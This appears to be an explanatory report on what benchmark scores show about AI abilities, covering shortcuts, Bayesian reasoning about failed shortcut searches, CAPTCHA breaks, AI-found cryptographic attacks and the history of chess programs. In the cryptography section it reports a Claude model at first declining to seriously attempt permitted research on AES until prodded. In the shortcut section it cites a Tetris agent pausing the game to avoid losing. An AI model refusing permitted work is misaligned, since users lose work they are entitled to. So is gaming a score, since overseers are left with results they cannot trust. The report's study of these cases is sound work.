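# What a benchmark can show, and how it depends on earlier failed attempts to find shortcuts

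## What is a shortcut, and why can a high score mislead?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems and, more ambitiously, to show that a system has some ability, such as commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension. Nobody can observe such an ability directly, so the score stands in for it. But a system can sometimes score highly by using a shortcut, a narrower method that does not require the ability, so researchers have long argued over what a high score shows. One answer is that it depends partly on how hard people have already looked for shortcuts and failed to find them.

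Most systems tested today are language models, which are programs that estimate which words, or pieces of words, are likely to come next in a text. They can write answers, essays or computer code by adding one likely piece after another.

A modern language model contains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, and it isn't aimed at any particular task. A training procedure runs through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting each next piece. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or do one job well. Both stages matter for testing because the pretraining text may contain the test questions, and fine-tuning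 on practice items may fit the model to the quirks of one test.

### The score and the ability behind it

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. Their example is GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Only the task and the metric exist as downloadable files. People want to know about the phenomenon, or target ability, but they have to infer it from the task and the metric, and that inference may be wrong.

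Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test score is evidence for a claim about what the test is meant to measure. With a team of 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. Even a small difference between the test questions and the problems a claim covers can weaken the evidence. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition taken without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on AIME questions is poor evidence of how well a model would do on the same kind of problem with awkward numbers.

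In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If reasoning benchmarks measured reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measured knowledge, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, was closer to the rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks.

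This does not prove that models use shortcuts, because strong models may be strong at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the abilities some statistical methods extract from benchmark scores often reflect little more than model size. Still, a benchmark's claim to measure a particular ability is a hypothesis, and scores alone do not confirm it.

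### Four kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is any way to score well on a test without the target ability. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the word a little more narrowly, for a decision rule that does well on a standard benchmark but fails when conditions change. To show how such a rule can escape notice, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, it did no better than chance, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shape.

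The new pictures were a fair test by the field's usual standard, which requires test items to come from the same source as the training items without repeating them. Such a test detects a system that has merely memorised its training set, but not one that relies on a regularity present in both sets, because the rules "look at the shape" and "look at the position" then give the same answers.

Shortcuts come in at least four kinds, which an invented test of planning ability can illustrate. The test has a thousand street maps, each with four candidate routes, and the system has to pick the quickest route on each map.

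- A task-specific method solves the task as set but carries over to little else: a programmer writes a routine that finds shortest paths on street maps and can do nothing besides.
- A dataset artefact is an accidental regularity in the test items that gives away answers: the author of the maps tended to put the right route third, and a program always picks the third.
- Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a system's training data: someone posted the maps online with their solutions, and a language model repeats the solutions.
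- A scoring exploit is a way to obtain a high score from a flaw in how answers are checked: the marking script counts a blank as correct, and a system hands in blanks.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a test of argument comprehension on which the language model BERT beat chance by detecting the word "not", and a game-playing algorithm that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. This reuse makes contamination more likely, because the items may already have been in the pretraining text.

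Artefacts, contamination and scoring exploits are defects in a test or its handling, and a careful author can repair them with fresh items or a better marking script. Those repairs don't help with the shortest-path routine, because it does find the quickest route and would find it on new maps too. The test is a sound measure of route-finding, and the mistake is to believe that finding routes requires a general ability to plan.

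### The claim that a task requires general intelligence

People have believed very strongly that some tasks have no shortcut. Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for problems so hard that solving one would amount to building a machine as intelligent as a person. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives computer vision and natural language as its examples. Calling a task AI-complete means claiming that no narrow method for it exists, so whatever does the task must have general intelligence.

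Montalvo modelled the term on "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. NP-complete problems are a large family of puzzles, including Sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. As Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, a fast method for any one of them would provably give a fast method for all. The comparison breaks down because nobody has proved that a machine able to hold a conversation must also be able to do everything else a person can.

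Instead, people had a record of failed attempts. The 1993 version of the Jargon File entry *AI-complete* bases its case on the failure of "all attempts so far (1993)". Ten years later, the entry had the same sentence with the date changed to 2003. People also argued that because humans need general abilities for these tasks, machines must need them too. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans".

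A difficult task can be done in ways unlike our own, but these are hard to imagine, which makes the argument from the human case persuasive. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to learn their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent colour discrimination disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

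*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why playing chess well is good evidence of general intelligence in people but not necessarily in machines. No person is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using a capacity that could have learned many other things. A machine may acquire the skill differently, so its skill doesn't show that it has general ability, even though general ability would be enough to produce that skill. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) recalls that researchers expected serious progress on chess to produce widely useful techniques, but it did not.

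Chollet argues that the intelligence stays with the engineer. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve one type of IQ test question and writes the solution as a program. The program will answer those questions correctly, but it can't take on other problems as the engineer could, because it is only a record of the engineer's thinking.

Chollet extends the point to systems that learn. A program could store examples of situations in a video game, each with a good move, and respond to any new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough examples it will play the game well, but that skill comes from the amount of data. Adding more examples would improve its play in that game but not in a different one.

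People often object that this line of thought changes the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that each time a machine did something clever, critics said it was not really thinking. Chollet replies that the objection confuses the process of intelligence with its product, which always occur together in humans. His reply seems right for hand-built programs, because the engineer did the thinking.

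But Chollet then draws a much bolder conclusion, that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range (the idea behind Chollet's ARC puzzles). This follows if "demonstrates" means "proves", but not if it means "is evidence for". Even if a system can have a skill without intelligence, we still need to know how often that happens, and a method that works only for that task may be far harder to find for some tasks than for others.

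### Whether an answer can reveal its cause

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, makes the most extreme form of the sceptical argument, that success on a test gives no information about how the system succeeded. Reasoning that "a system with general intelligence would pass; this system passed; therefore it has general intelligence" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Missing cookies do not show who took them, and a passing mark does not show whether a candidate knew the subject or had the answer key.

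This is correct as a point of deductive logic, but it would also rule out many reasonable inferences. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever commits the same fallacy, as does a teacher who infers knowledge from an exam mark. Both reason from an effect to its most likely cause, and how good the reasoning is depends on how likely the other causes are. If only one child was at home all afternoon, the empty cookie jar is fairly good evidence that the child ate the cookies. Roitblat's own treatment of the ARC puzzles relies on this kind of reasoning. Roitblat describes another way to pass, in which human labellers work out the patterns in advance and the model only reports them, and then argues that this is plausible, which would be unnecessary if the mere possibility of another route were enough.

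Philosophers had the same debate earlier about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and a machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell it from a person. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible turn of every possible conversation up to an hour long. It would pass, but Block said it "has the intelligence of a toaster". In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) accepts Block's point that passing does not logically guarantee intelligence, but asks whether such a machine could exist.

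A machine could not memorise replies for every possible long conversation, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, and so does the storage needed. Shieber takes an estimate that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits of information and generously raises it to 10^200. Even with that much storage, a memorising machine could cover conversations of only log₂(10^200) bits, or roughly 670. English carries about one bit per letter, so that is some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk.

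Luck is also a poor explanation for passing the test. Here, a machine counts as capable if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and it passes if it does so in more than three quarters of k conversations that the judge picks at random. The probability that an incapable machine passes is below e^(−k/16). For k = 1,000, this bound is about 1 in 10^27.

Shieber's argument rules out only luck and wholesale memorisation. A compact trick for producing sensible talk, if one exists, would still pass. The argument also requires a judge who can draw on the whole space of possible conversations, which most benchmarks don't have. The answer key to the invented route test, a thousand questions with four options each, takes up 2,000 bits, which a computer can store in the space of 250 letters. Memorisation is physically impossible for the conversation test but trivial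 for the route test, so a pass rules it out only for the conversation test. How much we can infer about the cause of a right answer depends on the test and the shortcuts available for it.

Physics settles that question for Block's machine but rarely for other shortcuts, so people have to investigate. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology: we should not credit a system with a high-level ability when shortcut learning explains the result well enough. Applying the rule requires knowing whether such an explanation exists. One way to find out is to build programs that lack what the test supposedly requires and see how they score. For example, researchers have run programs on questions about a film without showing them the film. A high score from such a program shows that the test has a shortcut, while a low score rules out one candidate, though others may remain.

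Similarly, mathematicians do not yet know whether fast methods for NP-complete problems exist. Aaronson notes that the ready explanation for the difficulty is that many clever people have tried to settle the question and failed. The field has since also proved that whole classes of technique cannot work. AI benchmarks seldom come with such proofs, but they may have a history of attempts to find shortcuts. This report examines the thesis that a pass is a better sign of the target ability when many capable people have already looked for a shortcut and failed to find one.

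## Why should failed attempts change what a pass means?

A failed attempt to find a shortcut doesn't alter the tested system or its answers, but it can change what a pass is evidence for, because it affects our estimate of how likely a system without the ability would be to pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much difference this makes.

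The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the evidence is a pass, this ratio is the diagnostic value of the pass. It equals the chance that a system with the target ability passes divided by the false-pass rate, which is the chance that a system without the ability passes.

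### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real benchmark. Suppose a new system has the target ability with probability 0.1, and a system with the ability passes with probability 0.9. Nobody knows whether the test has a shortcut, so we assign a probability of 0.5 that it does. A system without the ability passes half the time if there is a shortcut and never passes if there isn't.

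The false-pass rate is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 9 by 3.6 gives odds of 0.4, or a probability of about 0.29. The pass nearly triples the probability that the system has the ability, but the system probably still lacks it.

Now suppose ten teams each carry out a shortcut search, which is any effort to find a shortcut for a given test, and all ten fail. If a shortcut exists, each team has a 0.2 chance of finding it, independently of the others, so the probability that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.107. If no shortcut exists, they are certain to fail. The probability that a shortcut exists therefore falls to 0.107 / (0.107 + 1), or about 0.10. This lowers the false-pass rate to about 0.05 and raises the likelihood ratio of a pass to about 18.6, so a pass now raises the probability that the ability is present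 from 0.1 to about 0.67.

The failures are evidence only because the teams might have found a shortcut. If one had, the false-pass rate would have been 0.5, and a pass would have raised the probability from 0.1 to only 0.17. The attempts also have to be independent. Ten teams that run the same program on the same data count as one attempt, and after one failed attempt a pass raises the probability to 0.31.

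People who start with different opinions about shortcuts can also draw different conclusions from the same search record, which lists who has tried what on a test, with what methods and what results. After the same ten failures and a pass, someone who began 90% sure that a shortcut existed would give the ability a probability of only 0.29, the same probability the less suspicious person gave it before anyone had searched.

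A further assumption is that the tested system can find a shortcut that ten teams have missed as easily as any other. This could be wrong in either direction. A shortcut that is hard for people to find may also be hard for a system to find, which would make a pass more impressive. But training adjusts a system to whatever raises its score, so it may pick up a regularity that no person would think to look for.

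For the same reason, a pass is evidence about the test as well as the system. In the example, a pass after ten failed searches for a shortcut raises the probability that one exists from 0.10 back up to 0.39. A surprising pass is therefore a good reason to search again.

### Blind spots

We have assumed so far that every attempt has some chance of finding any shortcut that exists. But real searchers tend to share methods and training, and those methods may be unable to find some shortcuts. A blind spot is a shortcut that none of the methods tried so far could have found.

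Suppose, in the example, that if a shortcut exists, there is a 0.3 chance that it lies in a blind spot. Ten failures then have a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.107, or about 0.375, even if a shortcut exists. This makes them weaker evidence against a shortcut than before, and a pass gives the ability a probability of only 0.42. Even an unlimited number of failures of the same kind would raise that only to 0.46, because those methods cannot rule out shortcuts they cannot reach.

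| Search record | Probability that a shortcut exists | False-pass rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.29 |
| Shortcut found | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| Ten failures, no blind spot | 0.10 | 0.05 | 18.6 | 0.67 |
| Ten failures, with blind spot | 0.27 | 0.14 | 6.6 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited failures, with blind spot | 0.23 | 0.12 | 7.8 | 0.46 |

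Suppose someone then tries a new method that has the same 0.2 chance per attempt of finding the shortcuts in the blind spot. One failure by the new method raises the last figure from 0.42 to 0.45, about as much as ten more failures by the old methods would. Ten failures by the new method raise it to 0.67, the value it would have had without a blind spot.

In this example, it makes sense to start with the old methods, because they can reach 70% of the possible shortcuts and the new one can reach only 30%. But after just four failures, variety of methods matters more than the number of attempts. A long record of failed attempts can look impressive even if the attempts came from one way of thinking. This was largely the case for Winograd schemas, a set of pronoun puzzles that programs failed to solve for years before a different kind of program succeeded.

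The weak point of this calculation is the 0.3. Searchers can estimate how well their methods find familiar shortcuts, for instance by planting some in a test and counting how many they find. They can't plant shortcuts nobody has thought of, so they have to rely on judgement to estimate the size of the blind spot.

### Why a fail hardly changes its meaning

Before any searches, a system without the ability fails with probability 0.75 and a system with it fails with probability 0.1, so a fail is 7.5 times as likely from a system that lacks the ability. After ten failed searches with no blind spot, the ratio is about 9.5. A fail lowers the probability that the system has the ability from 0.1 to 0.015 before the searches and to 0.012 after them, so the searches barely change what a fail shows.

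Lowering the false-pass rate strengthens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a fail. Cutting the rate from 0.25 to 0.05 divides the denominator of the ratio for a pass by five, but it only raises the chance that an incapable system fails from 0.75 to 0.95. Even with proof that no shortcut exists, the ratio for a fail would be at most 10.

The strength of a fail as evidence depends much more on how often capable systems fail. If confusing instructions made them fail half the time, a fail after the ten searches would be only 1.9 times as likely from an incapable system as from a capable one. So a fail on a new benchmark that nobody has tried to beat can already be good evidence that a system falls short, provided that capable systems reliably pass. A pass becomes good evidence of capability later, after people have looked for shortcuts and failed to find them.

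### Severe tests

Philosophers of science have a related idea that doesn't depend on prior probabilities. Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, calls a claim severely tested to the extent that it has passed a test that probably would have found any flaws in it. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, splits the requirement into two parts. The data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. A pass on a benchmark meets the first part, but whether it meets the second depends on the false-pass rate.

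A search for shortcuts can also be a more or less severe test of the claim that no shortcut exists. Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, holds that there is good indication that an error is absent when it would very probably have been found if it existed, but wasn't. In the worked example, ten attempts would have found an existing shortcut with probability 0.89 without the blind spot and 0.62 with it. With the blind spot, no number of attempts by the same methods can raise the probability above 0.7. Mayo adds that sincerely trying to find flaws isn't enough. Ten teams that search sincerely but with the wrong tools have therefore not carried out a severe test.

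Mayo also distinguishes how probable a claim is from how well it has been tested. If a professor of French passes a multiple-choice French test in which the longest answer is always right, we can be sure the professor knows French, but the test has added almost nothing to our confidence. Similarly, a high probability that an AI system has some ability may come mostly from what people believed before the test, so it is worth reporting the likelihood ratio separately.

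But Mayo would not be satisfied with a likelihood ratio either. One objection is that a ratio compares a claim with a particular rival, which may leave out most of the ways the claim could be wrong. In Mayo's example, the claim is that 90% of swans are white and the rival is that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the rival, so the ratio in favour of 90% is infinite, but that swan does almost nothing to rule out 30% or any other figure.

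People make this mistake with benchmarks when they compare an able system only with one that guesses. As with Shieber's calculation for the Turing test, a high enough score rules out luck but not a shortcut. The worked example avoids this mistake by comparing the able system with any system that lacks the ability, however that system passes. This only works if the false-pass rate allows for shortcuts that nobody has listed, which the blind spot was meant to cover.

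Mayo's other objection is that likelihood ratios ignore how people selected the result. Suppose a developer tests ten systems, none of which has the ability, and announces a result only if one passes. In the example, the chance of having a pass to announce is about 0.5, twice the chance for a single system. A defender of Bayes' rule can reply that the evidence is then "at least one of ten passed", and calculate the ratio for that. This reply seems fair to me in principle, but it requires the developer to disclose the other nine tests.

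### Hard problems by agreement

AI researchers seldom record how hard people have tried to beat a test, but *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) made the failure of past attempts part of a definition. A CAPTCHA is an automatic test that most people can pass but current programs cannot. For example, Yahoo asked people to read a distorted word before opening a free email account, to stop programs from opening thousands.

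Von Ahn and colleagues point out that nobody can prove such a test to be beyond every program, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes. They therefore define difficulty by what people have managed so far. An AI problem, in their terms, is a set of instances with a probability distribution over them and a correct answer for each, and some fraction of people must be able to solve it. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if two conditions hold:

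- no current program answers correctly with probability at least δ while taking time at most τ;
- the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.

A test is a CAPTCHA if most people pass it and any program that often passes it could be used as part of a solution to some hard AI problem.

Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, criticizes this as democratic consensus, in which a problem must be hard if researchers say it is. He is partly right, since agreement alone is no evidence about a problem. But agreement among people who have tried and failed to solve it is some evidence, and von Ahn and colleagues had already pointed out that cryptographers rely on such agreement all the time. For instance, cryptographers assumed that nobody could factor 1024-bit integers in a reasonable time, because the best known methods could not.

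Von Ahn and colleagues describe some of the comparison's limits. If an attacker learns to factor 1024-bit numbers, a cryptographer can switch to 2048-bit ones, but AI problems have no equivalent setting that makes them harder. The nearest substitute is repetition, since a program that passes a CAPTCHA one time in ten will pass twice in a row only one time in a hundred. Repetition doesn't stop a program with a reliable shortcut, which will pass the second time as easily as the first. On the other hand, a CAPTCHA only has to resist attack while someone is using it, whereas encrypted messages may have to stay secret for years.

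Von Ahn and colleagues also require the designer to publish the test's code and hide only the random choices made each time the test is given. They reject a test that draws paragraphs from a secret book, because anyone who got hold of the book could pass without any advance in AI. Publication also makes failed attempts to find a shortcut more informative, because an attacker who knows exactly how a test works has a better chance of finding one.

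### How programs got past CAPTCHAs

Von Ahn and colleagues called their proposal a "win-win situation" because either a CAPTCHA would keep programs out, or someone would solve a useful AI problem by breaking it.

Some attacks on CAPTCHAs did use methods that had other applications, as the designers of the tests had hoped. In 2003, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik used a general technique for matching shapes to read the words in EZ-Gimpy, Yahoo's CAPTCHA, and succeeded 92% of the time. About ten years later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google trained a neural network that read the hardest distorted text in Google's own reCAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy. The same kind of network also read house numbers in street photographs.

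Researchers learned little about vision from other attacks. In 2007, Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad examined CAPTCHAs from a public web service that had held up well against good commercial text-reading software. They noticed that the service bent each letter without changing the number of pixels in it. Their program counted the pixels and looked up the letter in a table, and it broke most of the service's designs almost every time. The earlier failures had all come from software that tried to recognise shapes, so they could not have revealed that counting pixels would work.

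Strictly speaking, the pixel counter solved an AI problem as von Ahn and colleagues define one, because it gave the right answers for that set of images. They had noted that the difficulty depends mostly on the choice of distortions. The AI community had agreed that reading distorted text in general was hard, but a particular CAPTCHA could be far easier.

Attackers also got past CAPTCHAs without software that could read the images. Yampolskiy describes services that paid workers in developing countries to solve CAPTCHAs, and others that rewarded visitors with pornographic pictures for solving them. One program got through every time by exploiting a flaw in how some websites obtained their CAPTCHAs from a separate server. Design advice on Devopedia, a reference site for programmers, includes warnings against drawing CAPTCHAs from a fixed database or sending the solution to the visitor's computer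 along with the image.

Failed attempts by image-reading programs could not have revealed these weaknesses. The definition of a hard AI problem covers what programs can compute from the images, not hired workers or faulty servers. A record of searches for shortcuts in a benchmark has the same limitation if people have looked for patterns in the questions but have not examined the marking script.

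### A record depends on who searched

Cryptographers search for flaws more systematically than AI researchers do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes proposed encryption schemes and invites everyone to attack them before they are used. The attacks often succeed. During one NIST competition, researchers found that a laptop could break a candidate called SIKE in an hour. A scheme that survives this process has been searched for flaws about as thoroughly as anything in computing. Even so, its survival shows only that the researchers of the time couldn't break it with the methods they had.

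HAWK, a proposed scheme for signing digital messages, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, supervised by someone who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack used a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited, and cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

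A long record of failed attempts can also discourage new ones. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude to improve the known attacks on AES, the most widely used block cipher, it at first declined to make a serious attempt, explaining that "this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". After prodding, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones on a weakened version of AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. It did not break the full cipher. But if people or programs stop trying because others have failed, more years without a successful attack are not further evidence that the cipher is secure.

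In November 2026, Anthropic published a result that an internal Claude model had found about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several new encryption standards depend on the difficulty of certain lattice problems, which cryptographers expected to resist even quantum computers. Some lattices, called structured lattices, have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored this extra structure. Their failure was therefore weak evidence about attacks that would exploit it.

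The new attack does exploit it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, explains in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack is a quantum algorithm whose running time is quasi-polynomial for certain structured lattices. If n measures the size of each structured component, the time grows roughly as n^(log n), far more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, while 2^n is 2^1,024. These formulas leave out constants, which can be enormous.

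Here they are enormous, and the attack breaks none of the standards in use. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's two current structured-lattice standards. That is vastly more than the best earlier attacks need, and even those are far from feasible. The speed-up also appears only as n grows, whereas both standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components. After its own assessment, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards, though it urged organisations to move to them faster.

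Some people had suspected a blind spot. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls asking in 2022 why anyone should "dance on the ledge" by relying on structured lattices, when larger keys would allow a less structured problem that was less likely to have a clever solution. *The cr.yp.to blog* (2026) had already warned against building security on ideal lattices, a closely related structured kind, because of the damage earlier attacks had done. Searchers can therefore have some idea of their blind spots. If a problem or a benchmark's questions contain a regularity that nobody has yet exploited, that is a reason to expect one.

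Anthropic reported that the same search found no better attack on the mainstream unstructured systems, and no better attack by ordinary computers on either kind. CIRG treats these failures, together with new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers. As in the worked example, the failures count for more than another failure by familiar methods because the searcher had just found something new elsewhere.

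A public record may also omit successes. In December 2026, Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* that AI companies had privately told the US government of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Officials said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. There are good reasons to keep such discoveries secret, but doing so makes public silence harder to interpret. If half of the successful searchers in the worked example kept their shortcuts to themselves, a pass would be worth 0.44 instead of 0.67 after silence from all ten, even with no blind spot.

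CIRG has asked AI companies to share not only their successes but also what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they devoted to each. Benchmark authors would need the same information to estimate a false-pass rate, and they would also need a way to tell whether a pass came from a shortcut. Cryptographers can easily check a claimed break of a cipher by seeing whether it recovers the key, but when a program passes a benchmark by a new route, people may still disagree about whether it has found a shortcut or has the ability being tested.

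## Why did chess, Go and poker fall to narrow methods?

Games are among the oldest benchmarks in AI, and beating the best human players is about as clear a pass as any test allows. For years, programs failed to do this at chess, Go and poker, and then they won with methods that could do little else. Well-informed people had argued that winning at each game would require some broad human ability. We can now ask what an observer should have concluded from each game's record of failed attempts before the winning program appeared.

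### What people thought a chess champion would need

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1988) wrote in *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The paper first appeared in 1958, when all three were among the founders of AI. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page.

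Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a bolder claim in the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. It would also be as temperamental as a person, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a system and view it as a whole, and that a program with this ability could not be confined to one game. In the terms of the worked example above, he put the false-pass rate for beating every human at chess close to zero.

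*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) divides the people who built chess programs into two camps. The emulation camp wanted computers to play as humans do, while the engineering camp thought that what works for humans might not suit computers. The emulation camp dominated the early years, when there was more theory than practice, but the engineering camp took over in the 1970s with a method that has little in common with human thought.

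### How look-ahead search works

The method uses a search routine to generate the possible moves, the possible replies to each, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function then scores the position at the end of each sequence, giving higher scores to positions that are better for the computer. It might, for instance, add up the values of the pieces and adjust for features such as king safety.

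To choose a move, the program works backwards and assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the computer. This is the minimax rule. Suppose the computer has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each:

| Computer's move | After first reply | After second reply | After third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
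| B | 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Move B could lead to a 9, but a competent opponent would hold it to 2. The best choice is C, which guarantees 4.

The program needs to evaluate only seven of the nine positions. Once it knows that A is worth 3, it looks at the first reply to B and finds a 2. B can't be worth more than 2, so it is worse than A whatever the other replies lead to, and the program skips them. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the final choice. If the program had started with C, it could have rejected A and B after one reply each, with only five evaluations. Programmers therefore try to make the program search the most promising moves first.

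In chess, each further ply (a move by one player) multiplies the number of positions to search by about 38, according to Hsu and colleagues, but by only about six with alpha-beta pruning. Over 12 plies, pruning reduces the total from about 9 billion billion positions to about 2 billion.

Searching to a fixed depth also causes odd mistakes. If the search stops just after the computer captures a knight, the program counts the knight as won even if the opponent can recapture on the next move. Programmers fixed most of these errors by continuing the search through any sequence of captures until the position settled. They also searched more deeply along lines in which one player had only a single good reply. These fixes made the programs better at chess but didn't help them with unrelated tasks, such as discussing poetry.

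### Thirty years of failure, or thirty years of progress?

No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match under tournament conditions until 1997. Someone who recorded only passes and fails would have seen about 40 years of failure, which looks like strong evidence that chess had no shortcut. But chess players have ratings, and the ratings of the programs rose throughout:

| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
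|---|---|---|
| 1966 | MacHack-6 | 1,500 (average tournament player) |
| 1979 | Chess 4.x | 2,000 (expert) |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,200 (master) |
| 1988 | HiTech | 2,400 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2,552 (grandmaster) |

The figure for HiTech comes from Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. The others come from Hsu and colleagues, who put world champion Garry Kasparov's record rating at about 2,900. A straight line through the 1966 and 1979 figures reaches 2,900 in about 2002, and a line through the 1966 and 1990 figures reaches it around 1998. So when Hofstadter was writing, the ratings already suggested that a narrow program would become champion within a generation.

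Programmers also had reason to expect the rise to continue. During the 1970s, they found that each additional ply of search added about 200 rating points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points in their games. Computers were getting faster every year, which let them search more plies. In *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), Jonathan Schaeffer, who worked on game-playing programs, noted that no competitive chess program used AI's programming languages or methods of representing knowledge, because they were too slow.

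For the most part, work on narrow chess methods never stalled. The work that stalled was on programs meant to play as people do, and its failure was not evidence that narrow methods would stall too.

People who knew the ratings of chess programs still disagreed about how strong the programs would become. In 1990, Hsu and colleagues forecast that a machine searching a billion positions per second would reach a rating of 3,400 and might beat Kasparov as soon as 1992. Regan reports that in the same year Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had built HiTech, concluded from experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". In earlier experiments with Belle, the gain from each extra ply had shrunk beyond a depth of seven. In January 1988 Kasparov had dismissed the idea that a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000 ("No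 way"), but Deep Thought beat one ten months later.

The outcome fell between the two forecasts. Deep Blue, IBM's successor to Deep Thought, played Kasparov in 1996 and was level with him after four games, but he then identified its weaknesses and won the last two. The chess master David Levy had beaten the program Cray Blitz in the same way in 1984, by four games to none, although the two had similar playing strength. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, concluded that speed alone was apparently not enough. For the rematch, IBM's team put as much chess knowledge as it could into a new chip and made the weight of each feature adjustable, so the team could correct weaknesses between games.

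The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips and examined about 200 million positions per second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) estimates that Kasparov examined roughly two per second. The machine usually looked about 12 plies ahead, and up to about 40 in lines where the moves were forced. It won the six-game match by 3½ to 2½.

### Did Deep Blue refute Hofstadter?

Between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis revisited Hofstadter's speculation in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He wrote that Deep Blue "knows astonishingly little about chess". It could only produce an extraordinarily good next move, and could not say what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis considered the speculation thoroughly disproved even before Deep Blue beat the champion.

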